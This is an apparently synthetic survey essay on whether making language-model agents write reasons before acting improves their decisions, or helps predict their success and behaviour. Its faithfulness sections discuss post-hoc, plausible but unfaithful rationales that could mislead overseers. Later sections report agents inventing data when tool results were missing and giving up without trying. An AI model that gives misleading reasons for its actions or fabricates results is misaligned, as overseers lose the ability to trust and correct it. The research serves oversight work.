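# Requiring language models to state their reasoning before acting: what the stated reasons predict and what they reveal

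## What it means to require a rationale, and three ways it could help prediction

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word), draws one, appends it to the passage and repeats. Developers sometimes turn a model into an agent by letting its text trigger actions over one or more steps, such as running a search, making an offer in a negotiation or approving a loan, and feeding the results back to it.

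Developers often make an agent write down reasons for each action. A rationale is any text in which a model gives reasons for a decision, whether before or after making it. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer or action and on which that answer or action is conditioned. A self-explanation is a rationale in which the model explains its own answer to a reader. One paragraph can fit all three definitions, which makes the literature harder to read.

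Some people require a rationale to get better actions from the agent, and some to give auditors a record to read. Others want to predict whether the agent will finish its task, what it will do next, or what will happen to the people it makes decisions about.

### Reasons before the action and reasons after it

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) write the token-by-token procedure as a product of probabilities:

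P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor looks only backwards. A token can depend on everything to its left and on nothing to its right. Now let X stand for what the agent has read, R for its rationale and A for its action. A developer can ask for the two pieces of output in either order:

- reason first: P(R, A | X) = P(R | X) · P(A | X, R)
- reason after: P(R, A | X) = P(A | X) · P(R | X, A)

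The joint distribution of the rationale R and the action A can be factored in either order, but the response format determines which factors the model computes. In the reason-first format, R is part of the input from which the model computes A, so the written reasons can affect the action. In the reason-after format they cannot, because the model writes the action first.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested models that reason before driving a car or controlling a robot arm. They replaced a model's reasoning trace with an incorrect one while keeping the image and the model's parameters the same. The score on navigation commands (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This shows that the reasoning text can change the action, but Lin and colleagues don't claim that the original trace was the source of the original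 decision. They also report that their stronger models did better when the explanation came after the action, though they warn that the two formats differ in training as well as in order.

On tasks that need working-out, the reason-after format can sharply reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model must find numbers scattered through a passage of about 1,000 tokens and combine them in a formula. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, scored 91.8% when it wrote its reasoning first and 29.4% when it had to answer before writing any reasoning. Masked diffusion language models are an exception to the left-to-right argument, because they fill in all positions of a text over many passes and can settle the reasoning before the answer even when the answer appears first. One of these, LLaDA-8B, dropped only from 69.0% to 57.3% on the same benchmark.

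Whether a rationale comes before or after an action does not by itself establish whether it describes how the model chose that action. Before a model writes the first word of an action, it has already done a good deal of computation in its hidden states, the numbers inside it at each layer and position. A rationale written after the action cannot have influenced it, but could still report that computation correctly. A rationale written before the action may still be post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the action was already determined and the model produced reasons to fit it.

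### A justification field in a simulated market

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, provide a clear specimen of the reason-first format. They put language models into a laboratory asset market that economists had run with human participants in a study of 2008. Six agents forecast the price of a stock over 50 periods. The stock pays an average dividend of 3 per period and a bank account pays 5% interest, so the stock's fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The market price, however, depends on the forecasts:

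price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 100, it is about 98, so optimism largely bears itself out. The agents earn more the smaller their forecasting errors, and nobody tells them the formula. In each period they must reply in this form:

```
{"reasoning": "your reasoning here", "predictedValue": xx.xx}
```

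Saxena and colleagues put the first field, which their main text calls a "justification", before the number to give the models space to "think", including models not trained to produce a separate reasoning trace. They describe the record of reasons, their "logic trail", as a useful side-effect. Swapping the two fields would have kept this record but prevented the reasons from shaping the forecast in the same response. The reasons could still have shaped later forecasts, because each agent saw its own responses from the previous two periods.

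The researchers had another language model, Gemma3-27B, read the justifications from the early periods and mark which ones extrapolated the price along a curve and which ones anchored on a fundamental value. Markets with bubbles (a price above 300 for at least three periods running) had more of the first kind and fewer of the second. GPT-4.1 was an exception. Its justifications were full of non-linear methods, so anyone who read only those would have expected a bubble, but it tempered its actual forecasts, which were roughly linear, and its markets formed no bubbles.

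Another experiment bears on whether text before the action matters. Qwen3-14B has a switch for a separate block of "thinking" text before its reply, a layout common among recent reasoning models. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes this layout as a trace R between two markers, followed by an answer A. All 20 markets of Qwen3-14B agents formed bubbles with the switch on, compared with none of 40 with it off, and 95% of the bubbles passed a statistical test for speculation. Because the model and experimental conditions were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the extra text changed what the agents did. The change is hard to call an improvement, since mean squared forecasting errors across the models in the study were three to four orders of magnitude larger where bubbles formed. The agents without thinking text weren't good forecasters either,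 as 90% of them made provably biased forecasts.

### Three questions behind one word

In *Machine Spirits*, a "prediction" is the agent's own forecast, which it is paid for. The natural question is whether the agent makes better decisions when it has to write its reasons first, and the right comparison is with the same agent doing the same task without writing reasons. Prompting methods such as ReAct, which interleaves written thoughts with tool calls, aim for this kind of improvement.

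A second line of work leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate statistical predictor of an outcome, such as whether the agent completes its task, whether a borrower repays or what a person chooses. The predictor's inputs, called features, are variables such as income or the number of steps taken so far. To use a rationale as a feature, researchers usually convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then compare how well the predictor performs with and without the embedding. The improvement from adding the rationale to the other features is its added information.

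Researchers often measure that improvement in AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a predictor gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two loans that later default, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that are repaid. The defaulted loan has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a defaulted and a repaid loan, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If adding a rationale to the other features raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80, the rationale has improved the prediction. An AUROC of 0.75 from the rationale alone doesn't show an improvement, because the other features may already contain the same information.

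A rationale could also help a reader predict what the model will do in other cases. This is called simulatability, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer, also a language model, sees the patient's description and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain, which was positive for all 18 models they evaluated. They randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first, so the result isn't specific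 to either order.

Success on one of these questions does not imply success on the others. An agent may choose better after writing out its reasoning, even if that reasoning does not help an outside predictor. An explanation may reveal exactly how a model will treat the next patient but be useless for identifying who is ill, because the model's criteria are bad.

### Faithful and plausible

None of the three questions is directly about whether the rationale is true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sharply distinguishes plausible rationales, which readers find convincing, from faithful ones, which report what drove the decision. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may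 be the worst outcome there, because it could lead the judge to trust reasoning that did not happen.

Jacovi and Goldberg also show that a rationale can be useful without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer. Embeddings of rationales can be useful in the same way. If an agent writes vaguer rationales when it is about to fail, a statistical predictor that uses the embeddings will do better because of the vagueness, regardless of the reasons the agent gives.

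Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a related complaint about language models that explain human choices. If one program predicted a choice and a second added a fluent explanation, the pair would pass most of the tests people use to credit a model with explaining the choice. Faithfulness needs separate evidence, which is always indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

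### How a rationale could add information

There is a limit on what a rationale can contribute to the second kind of prediction, and it follows from elementary probability. Let X be everything the model read, R the rationale and Y the outcome that a predictor is after. Suppose the model generates R from X alone, apart from the random draws it makes when it picks tokens, and suppose that Y does not depend on the model. Then, once X is known, Y and R have nothing more to do with each other:

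P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | X) · P(R | X)

Divide both sides by P(R | X) and the left-hand side becomes the probability of the outcome for someone who has both X and R:

P(Y | X, R) = P(Y | X)

Y is independent of the rationale R given X, so a predictor that already makes the best possible use of X gains nothing from R, even if R is well reasoned.

Real predictors do not make the best possible use of X. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, take the case of an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory the encrypted text contains everything the plain text does, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. For any reader who cannot break the code it contains next to nothing. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that someone is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the smallest average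 surprise about Y (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) that any member of V can reach from X. The added information of the rationale is then

H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

Under the two suppositions above, this is zero if V is unrestricted, but it can be positive if V is restricted. The rationale can make existing information about the outcome more usable without adding any, a point *Data Checklist* (2024) makes about features in general. For example, a linear predictor that receives a borrower's debt and income cannot divide one by the other, but it can use the ratio if the model calculates it in the rationale.

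A rationale can also supply background knowledge, which helps most when the predictor has little data. Suppose an applicant works at a ski resort and asks for a loan in April. Both facts are in X, but if the predictor was trained on 200 past loans, those loans probably don't include this combination. A language model trained on a lot of text about seasonal work may mention that the applicant's income is about to stop. This advantage should disappear with enough past loans and a flexible enough predictor. Gemini-3-Flash showed such background knowledge in its justifications in *Machine Spirits*, where it sometimes referred to the formula for the market price, which was not in its instructions. When asked directly, it also identified the original experiment and its main result.

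Such knowledge can violate the argument's first assumption. If the model's training text included the outcome, then R depends on Y by a path that does not run through X, and the rationale will look more informative than it could be for an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by asking the models how high the bubbles in the human experiment had gone, and none came near the correct figure of about 1,000. Another error arises when the model reads a whole document but the baseline predictor gets only a few columns of a table. The rationale then contains facts from the document that the baseline lacks, so the gain is little evidence that reasoning helps. A fair baseline has to include X in the form the model received.

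The second supposition, that the outcome does not depend on the model, is false for many outcomes of interest, such as the market price in *Machine Spirits*. Someone who knows all six forecasts can compute the current price exactly, so this period's rationales add nothing. But predicting next period's price before the agents have replied means predicting their forecasts, and their earlier reasons might well help with that.

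When Y is the model's own later behaviour, a rationale can provide information that no study of X would, in two ways. First, several rules may fit what the model has done so far, and the rationale may reveal which one it is using. Second, the rationale may stay in the text from which the model computes its later actions, and so influence them. This second way does not require a faithful rationale. If a model invents a reason for its first action and then acts in keeping with it, the model becomes easier to predict, even though the reason was false when it was written. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the model produces a single output for each input, so the explanation is presumably not in the input when the model is given the altered patient, which would leave only the first way.

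### A loan agent with two possible rules

Suppose a bank runs an agent that uses an income rule half the time and a job-tenure rule the other half. Under the income rule, it approves anyone who earns at least 40,000 a year. Under the tenure rule, it approves anyone who has held the same job for at least two years. The agent applies the same rule to two applicants in a row. An observer knows all this and sees both application forms, but doesn't see which rule the agent is using.

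The first applicant earns 55,000 and has been in the job for six years. Both rules lead to approval, so the observer can't tell from the approval which rule the agent is using. The second applicant earns 52,000 and started five months ago, so the agent would approve under the income rule and reject under the tenure rule. Without a reason, the observer predicts the second decision correctly 50% of the time. If the agent gives a truthful reason for its first decision ("approved because of income"), the observer is right every time.

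Now let the stated reason name the right rule only 70% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the income rule is in force when the agent cites income is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

and the observer's accuracy is 70%. That is two-fifths of the way from guessing to certainty. In Shannon's units the reason has fared worse: a truthful one carries a full bit about the second decision, and this one carries about 0.12 of a bit. The observer cannot sort the false reasons from the true ones by reading them, either. The first applicant does have a good income and does have a long-held job, so both reasons are equally plausible.

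These figures assume that the stated reason does not influence the second decision. If the agent instead rereads its reason and applies the rule it named, the observer's accuracy returns to 100%, even though 30% of the reasons still misreport what drove the first decision.

The choice of cases matters just as much. If the first applicant instead earns 55,000 and has been in the job for five months, the rules disagree on the first case too, and an approval can only have come from the income rule. The observer can then predict the second decision with 100% accuracy from the action alone, so a truthful reason adds nothing. An observer who believes an unreliable reason over the action falls back to 70%. The agent is equally truthful in both versions, but the measured gain from a truthful reason is 50 points in the first and zero in the second. A small gain in an experiment may therefore mean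 that the explanations were poor, or that the earlier actions had already revealed the rule.

The agent's reasons don't help predict repayment, however, once the predictor has the full form. Suppose 90% of applicants with the first form (55,000 a year, six years in the job) would repay a loan if they got one. The agent's rule doesn't affect this rate, so 90% would repay whether the stated reason for approval was "income" or "tenure", and whether or not it was truthful. If adding the agent's reasons did improve a predictor of repayment, the bank should first check whether it had left the length of employment out of the predictor's inputs.

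## Whether agents decide better when they must reason first

Developers who make an agent write reasons before it acts mostly hope that it will act better. The reasons may also help them debug failures. A log of tool calls records what the agent did, and the reasons may help show whether it misread a search result or never had a workable plan. An overseer who must approve a payment before the agent sends it can read the reasons as well as the command. Both of these uses require reasons that are at least roughly faithful. Reasoning could improve decisions without being faithful, and an improvement is easier to check, by comparing success rates with and without the reasoning.

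### ReAct and the comparison with acting alone

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the prompting method that made the practice popular, and argued for it on all of these grounds. The paper adds that a person can correct an agent mid-task by editing its thoughts.

At each step t an agent has a context c_t, which consists of its observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action from a set A of things it can do. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. An action from L is a "thought". It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation, so its only effect is to lengthen the context for the next action:

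c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought)

On question-answering tasks, the agent repeats a fixed cycle of thought, action and observation. On tasks with long runs of simple actions, such as the household-chore text game ALFWorld, the model decides when to write a thought. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent without thoughts looks for a pepper shaker at a sink, doesn't register that the shaker isn't there, and keeps issuing commands that cannot work. In a thought, it could have noted that the sink was the wrong place.

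The researchers' cleanest test used PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and Fever consists of claims that Wikipedia may support or refute. The agent could search for an article, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. Its prompt contained a few worked examples with handwritten thoughts. For the baseline, the researchers deleted the thoughts from those examples, so the model acted without writing any. Including thoughts raised the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA from 25.7% to 27.4% and accuracy on Fever from 58.9% to 60.9%.

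These gains are small, and the HotpotQA result looks even weaker compared with a model without tools, which got 28.7% right from memory. The search tool was deliberately crude, returning the first five sentences of an article, so thoughts seem to have recovered part of what the agent lost by relying on it. The best scores, 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on Fever, came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over 21 reasoning traces written without tools.

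The paper's better-known figures are gains of 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Those gains are over systems that other researchers had trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, so they include any advantage that comes from using a model as large as PaLM rather than from writing out thoughts. Yao and colleagues report that ReAct also beat acting without thoughts on both tasks.

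They also read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from plain chain of thought. Invented facts accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's, and ReAct commonly got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. A developer could act on that diagnosis, which supports the debugging argument. However, the diagnosis covers only errors visible in the text and doesn't establish whether the text explains the action.

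### How much the worked examples contribute

Each ALFWorld prompt in ReAct contained two worked examples of the same type of chore as the one the agent had to do. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, suspected that this resemblance was doing most of the work. PaLM was no longer available, so they used newer models and varied the prompt in several ways. In one version, they gathered all the thoughts in each example into a single block before the first action. In another, they replaced each thought with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. In a third, they took both examples from a different type of chore. Success rates on ALFWorld, in per cent, were:

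| Model | Actions only | ReAct | Thoughts all at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues base their main conclusion, that the models were imitating their examples, on the last column. The chores share up to 80% of their actions, and heating an object includes putting it somewhere, yet examples of one chore were almost useless for another. Some models were also sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced words in the examples with synonyms (such as "aerosolbottle" for "spraybottle"), GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only about three points.

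This is strong evidence that ReAct agents of that generation needed closely matched examples. It doesn't measure what the thoughts contributed, because an agent without thoughts might have collapsed in the same way. The other columns give mixed evidence on that. Interleaved thoughts helped two models and hurt the other two, lowering GPT-4's score by 43 points. Bhambri and colleagues argue from the placebo results that the content of the thoughts hardly mattered. That fits GPT-3.5-Turbo, but Claude Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30% with placebos, well below its score with no thoughts. The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus on only 60 tasks each, so a gap of ten points could be chance, though one of 27 is unlikely to be.

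The version with all the thoughts at the start also makes the model reason before acting, and it beat acting alone for every model except GPT-4. The critique is therefore stronger evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions than against reasoning first. An agent can plan everything in advance in ALFWorld because nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it, which isn't true of many real tasks.

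Thoughts may be useless to some of these models because the models often can't carry out even a good plan. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct gave an invalid command 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so about 80% of the time.

### Which decisions gain from reasoning

Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning traces without any examples. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) used a framework called LaRMA to compare five of these reasoning models with three ordinary ones on nine kinds of agent task. The largest gains were in planning. When asked to produce a valid sequence of actions for a goal, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 94% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91%, against 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for GPT-4o.

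The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on household chores and web shopping, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest. On a test of calling the right tool with the right parameters, the ordinary models scored between 83% and 89%, while DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 16%. Zhou and colleagues concluded from the outputs that these two models tended to make up data when real results were unavailable. Reasoning doesn't have to cause this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on the same test. It also doesn't guarantee good planning, since GLM-Zero, another reasoning model, produced no valid plans.

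LaRMA compares models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. All of them also ran in the ReAct loop, so even the ordinary models wrote thoughts. The study is therefore better evidence about models trained for long reasoning than about a requirement to reason.

Turning one model's thinking text on and off allows a closer comparison. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using tools under complex constraints, found that most models improved with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) made Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Opus think before each action in simulated physical environments. Their scores rose on perception and planning but fell significantly on tasks requiring precise movements, such as alignment and navigation. LaRMA found broadly the same division between working out what to do and doing it.

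Transcripts of failures suggest some ways that thinking does harm. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that worked through a calculation in its reasoning trace, reached a confident wrong answer and never ran the code tool that it used correctly with thinking off. Another agent reasoned that a document must be inaccessible and gave up without trying to fetch it. *CCTU* reports a model that never called a tool because it assumed it had already done so. In each case, the agent wrote down a conclusion and acted on it without checking it. The danger is easy to see in ReAct's format, which puts thoughts and observations in the same context and doesn't require the model to trust observations more. These cases were selected, so they don't show how common such failures are.

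The increase in token use is more certain. In a test on setting up simulations of mechanical systems, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that thinking lengthened responses from several dozen tokens to a few thousand. Overall success rose by 5% to 9% for three models and fell for some Qwen models. (One of the three, gpt-oss:20b, had no "off" setting and was compared at low and medium effort.) An agent may reason at this length at every step. At 2,000 tokens a step, a 30-step task requires 60,000 tokens of reasoning, which adds both delay and expense. Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that reasoning models took longer, but in their overview of the results they report that ordinary models did.

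More reasoning doesn't reliably improve performance. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested four models at every level of reasoning effort on its 125 interactive puzzles of spatial understanding, and only some of the models did better at higher levels. Among ten models run at medium effort, the stronger ones wrote more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, though no more overall than the weaker ones, which wrote almost as much on easy puzzles as on hard ones. If this holds for other tasks, requiring a reason of a certain length before every action will waste tokens on easy steps. On their longer tasks, Yao and colleagues had already let the model decide when to write a thought.

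### What training on reasoning improves

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that succeed more often after training on reasoning traces followed by actions have learned to reason their way to better actions. They got two actions from the model in the same situation. For one, the model wrote its reasoning first as usual. For the other, the researchers began its reply with the marker that opens an action, which forced it to act at once. They repeated this on copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, on household chores, science experiments in a text game, and tool calls.

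Throughout training, the model acted better when it reasoned in writing first, so the requirement still helped at the end. The gap between actions with and without written reasoning stayed roughly flat while both improved. It should have widened if training had mainly improved the use of written reasoning. Much of what the model gained from learning to reason therefore also improved its actions when it wrote no reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the same flat gap when they asked GPT-5.4 to judge which of two actions was better in a given situation. Its judgments agreed with human ones in 93 of the 100 cases they checked.

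The forced actions are an imperfect baseline. A model that always reasoned first in training may do worse when it has to act at once than a model trained to act directly, because the situation is unfamiliar. If so, the comparison overstates the value of the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with a trace that supported a different action. Copies of the model from later in training were more likely than earlier ones to stick with the action they would have chosen without reasoning. This is one sign that a decision can be largely settled before the reasoning begins. The researchers think this happens because an agent's prompt, which includes instructions and the history of earlier steps, is much longer than its reasoning. Nearly 80% of the model's attention goes to the prompt when it writes an action, so in their view, training on the action mostly strengthens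 the direct route from prompt to action. On mathematics and medical questions, which have short prompts, the answers given with and without reasoning did not grow more alike during training.

As a remedy based on this account, they trained the model on only the reasoning tokens, not the action tokens, in a random 30% of training examples. With reinforcement learning, this raised the success rate on unfamiliar types of household chore from 44% to 52% for Qwen3-4B and from 86% to 89% for Qwen3-8B. Success on familiar types barely changed. This pattern fits the idea that an agent can act well directly from habit on tasks like those it trained on, but that reasoning matters more on other tasks.

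### Asking for a reason changes the choice

Many decisions have no correct answer, so they can't be scored by task success, the measure used so far. One can still test whether asking for reasons changes what the model chooses. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices involving risk. In one, option A was an 80% chance of 5,000 and option B was 3,500 for certain. The expected value of A is 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000, so someone who cares only about the average payoff takes A. The researchers also presented each choice as a loss. In that version of this example, the same person takes B, because a certain loss of 3,500 is better than an average loss of 4,000.

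The prompt asked for either the letter of the chosen option alone, the letter with one brief sentence of explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how closely a model's choices across all versions of the questions correlated with those of an expected-value maximiser.

For most models, a one-sentence explanation raised the correlation. Asking for a mathematical explanation instead often lowered it again, even though that request encourages the model to work out the expected values. This pattern was most consistent among conversational models, those without training for mathematical reasoning, although Claude-4.5-Haiku moved away from expected value with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed. Ge and colleagues suggest that asking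 a conversational model for mathematics may make it wordier without making it more rational.

The result is more puzzling because the prompt asks for the letter "plus" an explanation. A conversational model that follows this order chooses before it explains, so only the request for an explanation can affect its choice. The request may make the text resemble situations in which people choose more carefully. Some models may also have ignored the order and calculated first. Ge and colleagues say that they did not separate the effects of explaining before and after choosing, so we can't tell from their experiment which account is right.

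Asking an agent for its reasons can change its decisions. Someone who collects an agent's decisions without reasons, then runs it again with a request for reasons, may get explanations of different decisions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only three basic pairs of options. In one pair the expected values were 33 and 32.64, so a model that chose the lower one would give up only 0.36 in expected value.

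*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with thinking text on and off. The first test was whether the models' preferences satisfied the axioms of expected-utility theory. Two of these are transitivity and independence. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse the preference between them. Across model families and sizes, models followed the axioms more consistently with thinking on.

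Next, the researchers offered a choice between a sure amount S and a gamble that pays G with probability p. The difference in expected value is

ΔEV = pG − S

ΔEV is the expected value of a gamble minus the sure amount offered instead. For a 10% chance of $100 against a sure $5, ΔEV is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, which favours the gamble. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B nearly always took the gamble when ΔEV was positive and refused it when ΔEV was negative, switching sharply around zero. It also strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to an equivalent one with unknown odds.

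Thinking also made the models easier to steer with emotional prompts. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to be angry, it gambled more, even at a negative ΔEV. In one trace, the model calculates that it should gamble, writes that the user wants it to show fear, and declines. With thinking off, the emotional prompts had largely superficial effects on many tasks. Written reasoning helps the model apply whatever the prompt supplies, whether arithmetic or an instruction to be afraid.

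More coherent choices are not always better. Maximising expected value is right for an agent that places thousands of small bets, but could be wrong for one that manages a family's savings. In markets, the outcome also depends on other agents. In *Machine Spirits*, thinking text made Qwen3-14B traders worse at forecasting.

### Stating a trade before making an offer

Negotiation tests the requirement over several turns against an opponent who responds. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to agree on, such as the price, delivery date and warranty. Each copy had private weights for how much each term mattered, which left room for trades. For example, a seller who doesn't care about colour can give way on it and ask for a higher price. In some runs, the agents also received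 a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

The model wrote a reasoning trace before every offer. The traces of informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but this didn't make them better bargainers. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract). Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted without getting enough in return.

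Cosentino and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement. Before each offer, both agents had to name a term they would concede, a term they wanted in return, and the exact package. The baseline agents still wrote free-form reasoning, so this experiment tests whether prescribing what the reasoning must contain helps. The researchers judged from the example traces that individual turns looked more strategic.

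The agreements were no more efficient when the statement was required. A contract is Pareto-efficient if no other contract would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Among informed agents, the average distance from the nearest such contract was 0.053 without the statement and 0.058 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Among uninformed agents, the distance also rose, from 0.084 to 0.095. Informed agents failed to reach a deal in 13% of negotiations without the statement and 20% with it. With 100 negotiations in each group, that difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the statement helped.

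One exchange in the paper suggests why it was not enough for each turn to be sensible on its own. The buyer proposed a reasonable concession and asked for something in return. The seller replied with a reasonable package of its own instead of building on that offer, and the two packages interfered with each other.

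## Reasoning text as a feature for predicting whether an agent succeeds

Reasoning that doesn't improve an agent's decisions may still help others predict their outcomes. A company that runs thousands of agents wants to know which attempts are going wrong so that it can stop them or have a person step in. It usually has a log of each agent's actions and their results, so the reasoning text is worth giving to a predictor only if it adds information that the log lacks.

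*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) makes this comparison in an appendix. The paper mainly develops a predictor of success for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts each task many times and a controller can save computation by stopping attempts whose outcome is already clear. The predictor reads only actions and observations, and the appendix explains why it excludes the reasoning.

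### Fifty attempts at the same task

The tasks came from Tau2-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and calls functions that look up or change records. An attempt succeeds if the final state of the database and the information given to the customer match the task's specification. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking made 50 attempts at each task. The researchers discarded tasks on which it always succeeded or always failed, and used 37 of the rest to test whether reasoning text predicts success.

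Each turn produces three texts: the reasoning, the action (a message to the customer, a function call or both) and the observation (the function's result or the customer's reply). The researchers used a frozen encoder, one they did not adjust for this task, to convert each text into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. They represented each turn by its action and observation embeddings joined together, by its reasoning embedding alone, or by all three joined.

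They then trained a separate small classifier for each task on two-thirds of the attempts, about 33, and used it to predict the outcomes of the rest. They repeated this so that each third served once as the test set. All comparisons are between attempts at the same task, so recognising that some tasks are harder than others doesn't improve a classifier's score.

Attempts differ in length, so a classifier needs some summary of them. One method averages the turns into a single vector v, which discards their order. The simpler of two classifiers then compares v with the average success and the average failure in the training set:

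score = cos(v, average success) − cos(v, average failure)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The other classifier, a support vector machine, can separate successes from failures with a curved boundary.

The second method sorts similar turns from all attempts at a task into clusters, or "states". One state might contain the turns in which the agent looks up an order and finds it. An attempt becomes a sequence of state numbers, such as 4, 4, 7, 2, and a text classifier learns which states, or short runs of states, tend to accompany success. For each method, Gill and colleagues report the best result among the classifiers they tried, which flatters all the scores slightly. The AUROCs were:

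| Input to the classifier | Averaged embeddings | Clustered states |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Reasoning alone | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| All three | 0.906 | 0.852 |

The reasoning predicts success well on its own. Adding it to the actions and observations lowered the averaged score by 0.004. This is too small to matter, because the score without reasoning varied by about 0.01 between test sets. With clustered states, adding the reasoning lowered the AUROC by 0.064.

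Gill and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is redundant but note that their evidence covers one model and one benchmark. The other two models they studied did not expose their reasoning. The paper dates from October 2026 and seems to have no replication yet.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

Success on Tau2-Bench depends on the database and on what the agent told the customer, and both follow from its actions. An ideal predictor with the full log of a finished attempt would therefore gain nothing from the reasoning. The experiment could only test whether the reasoning helps a simple classifier with about 33 examples, and there was no sign that it does. The baseline also includes everything the agent told the customer, so any reasons it gave them already count as actions.

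By the same test, the observations are redundant too. With averaged embeddings, actions alone scored 0.910, the same as actions and observations together, although observations alone scored 0.878. The three kinds of text seem to give overlapping accounts of the same events. For example, an agent whose function call fails receives an error message, writes in its reasoning that the call failed, and tries another call.

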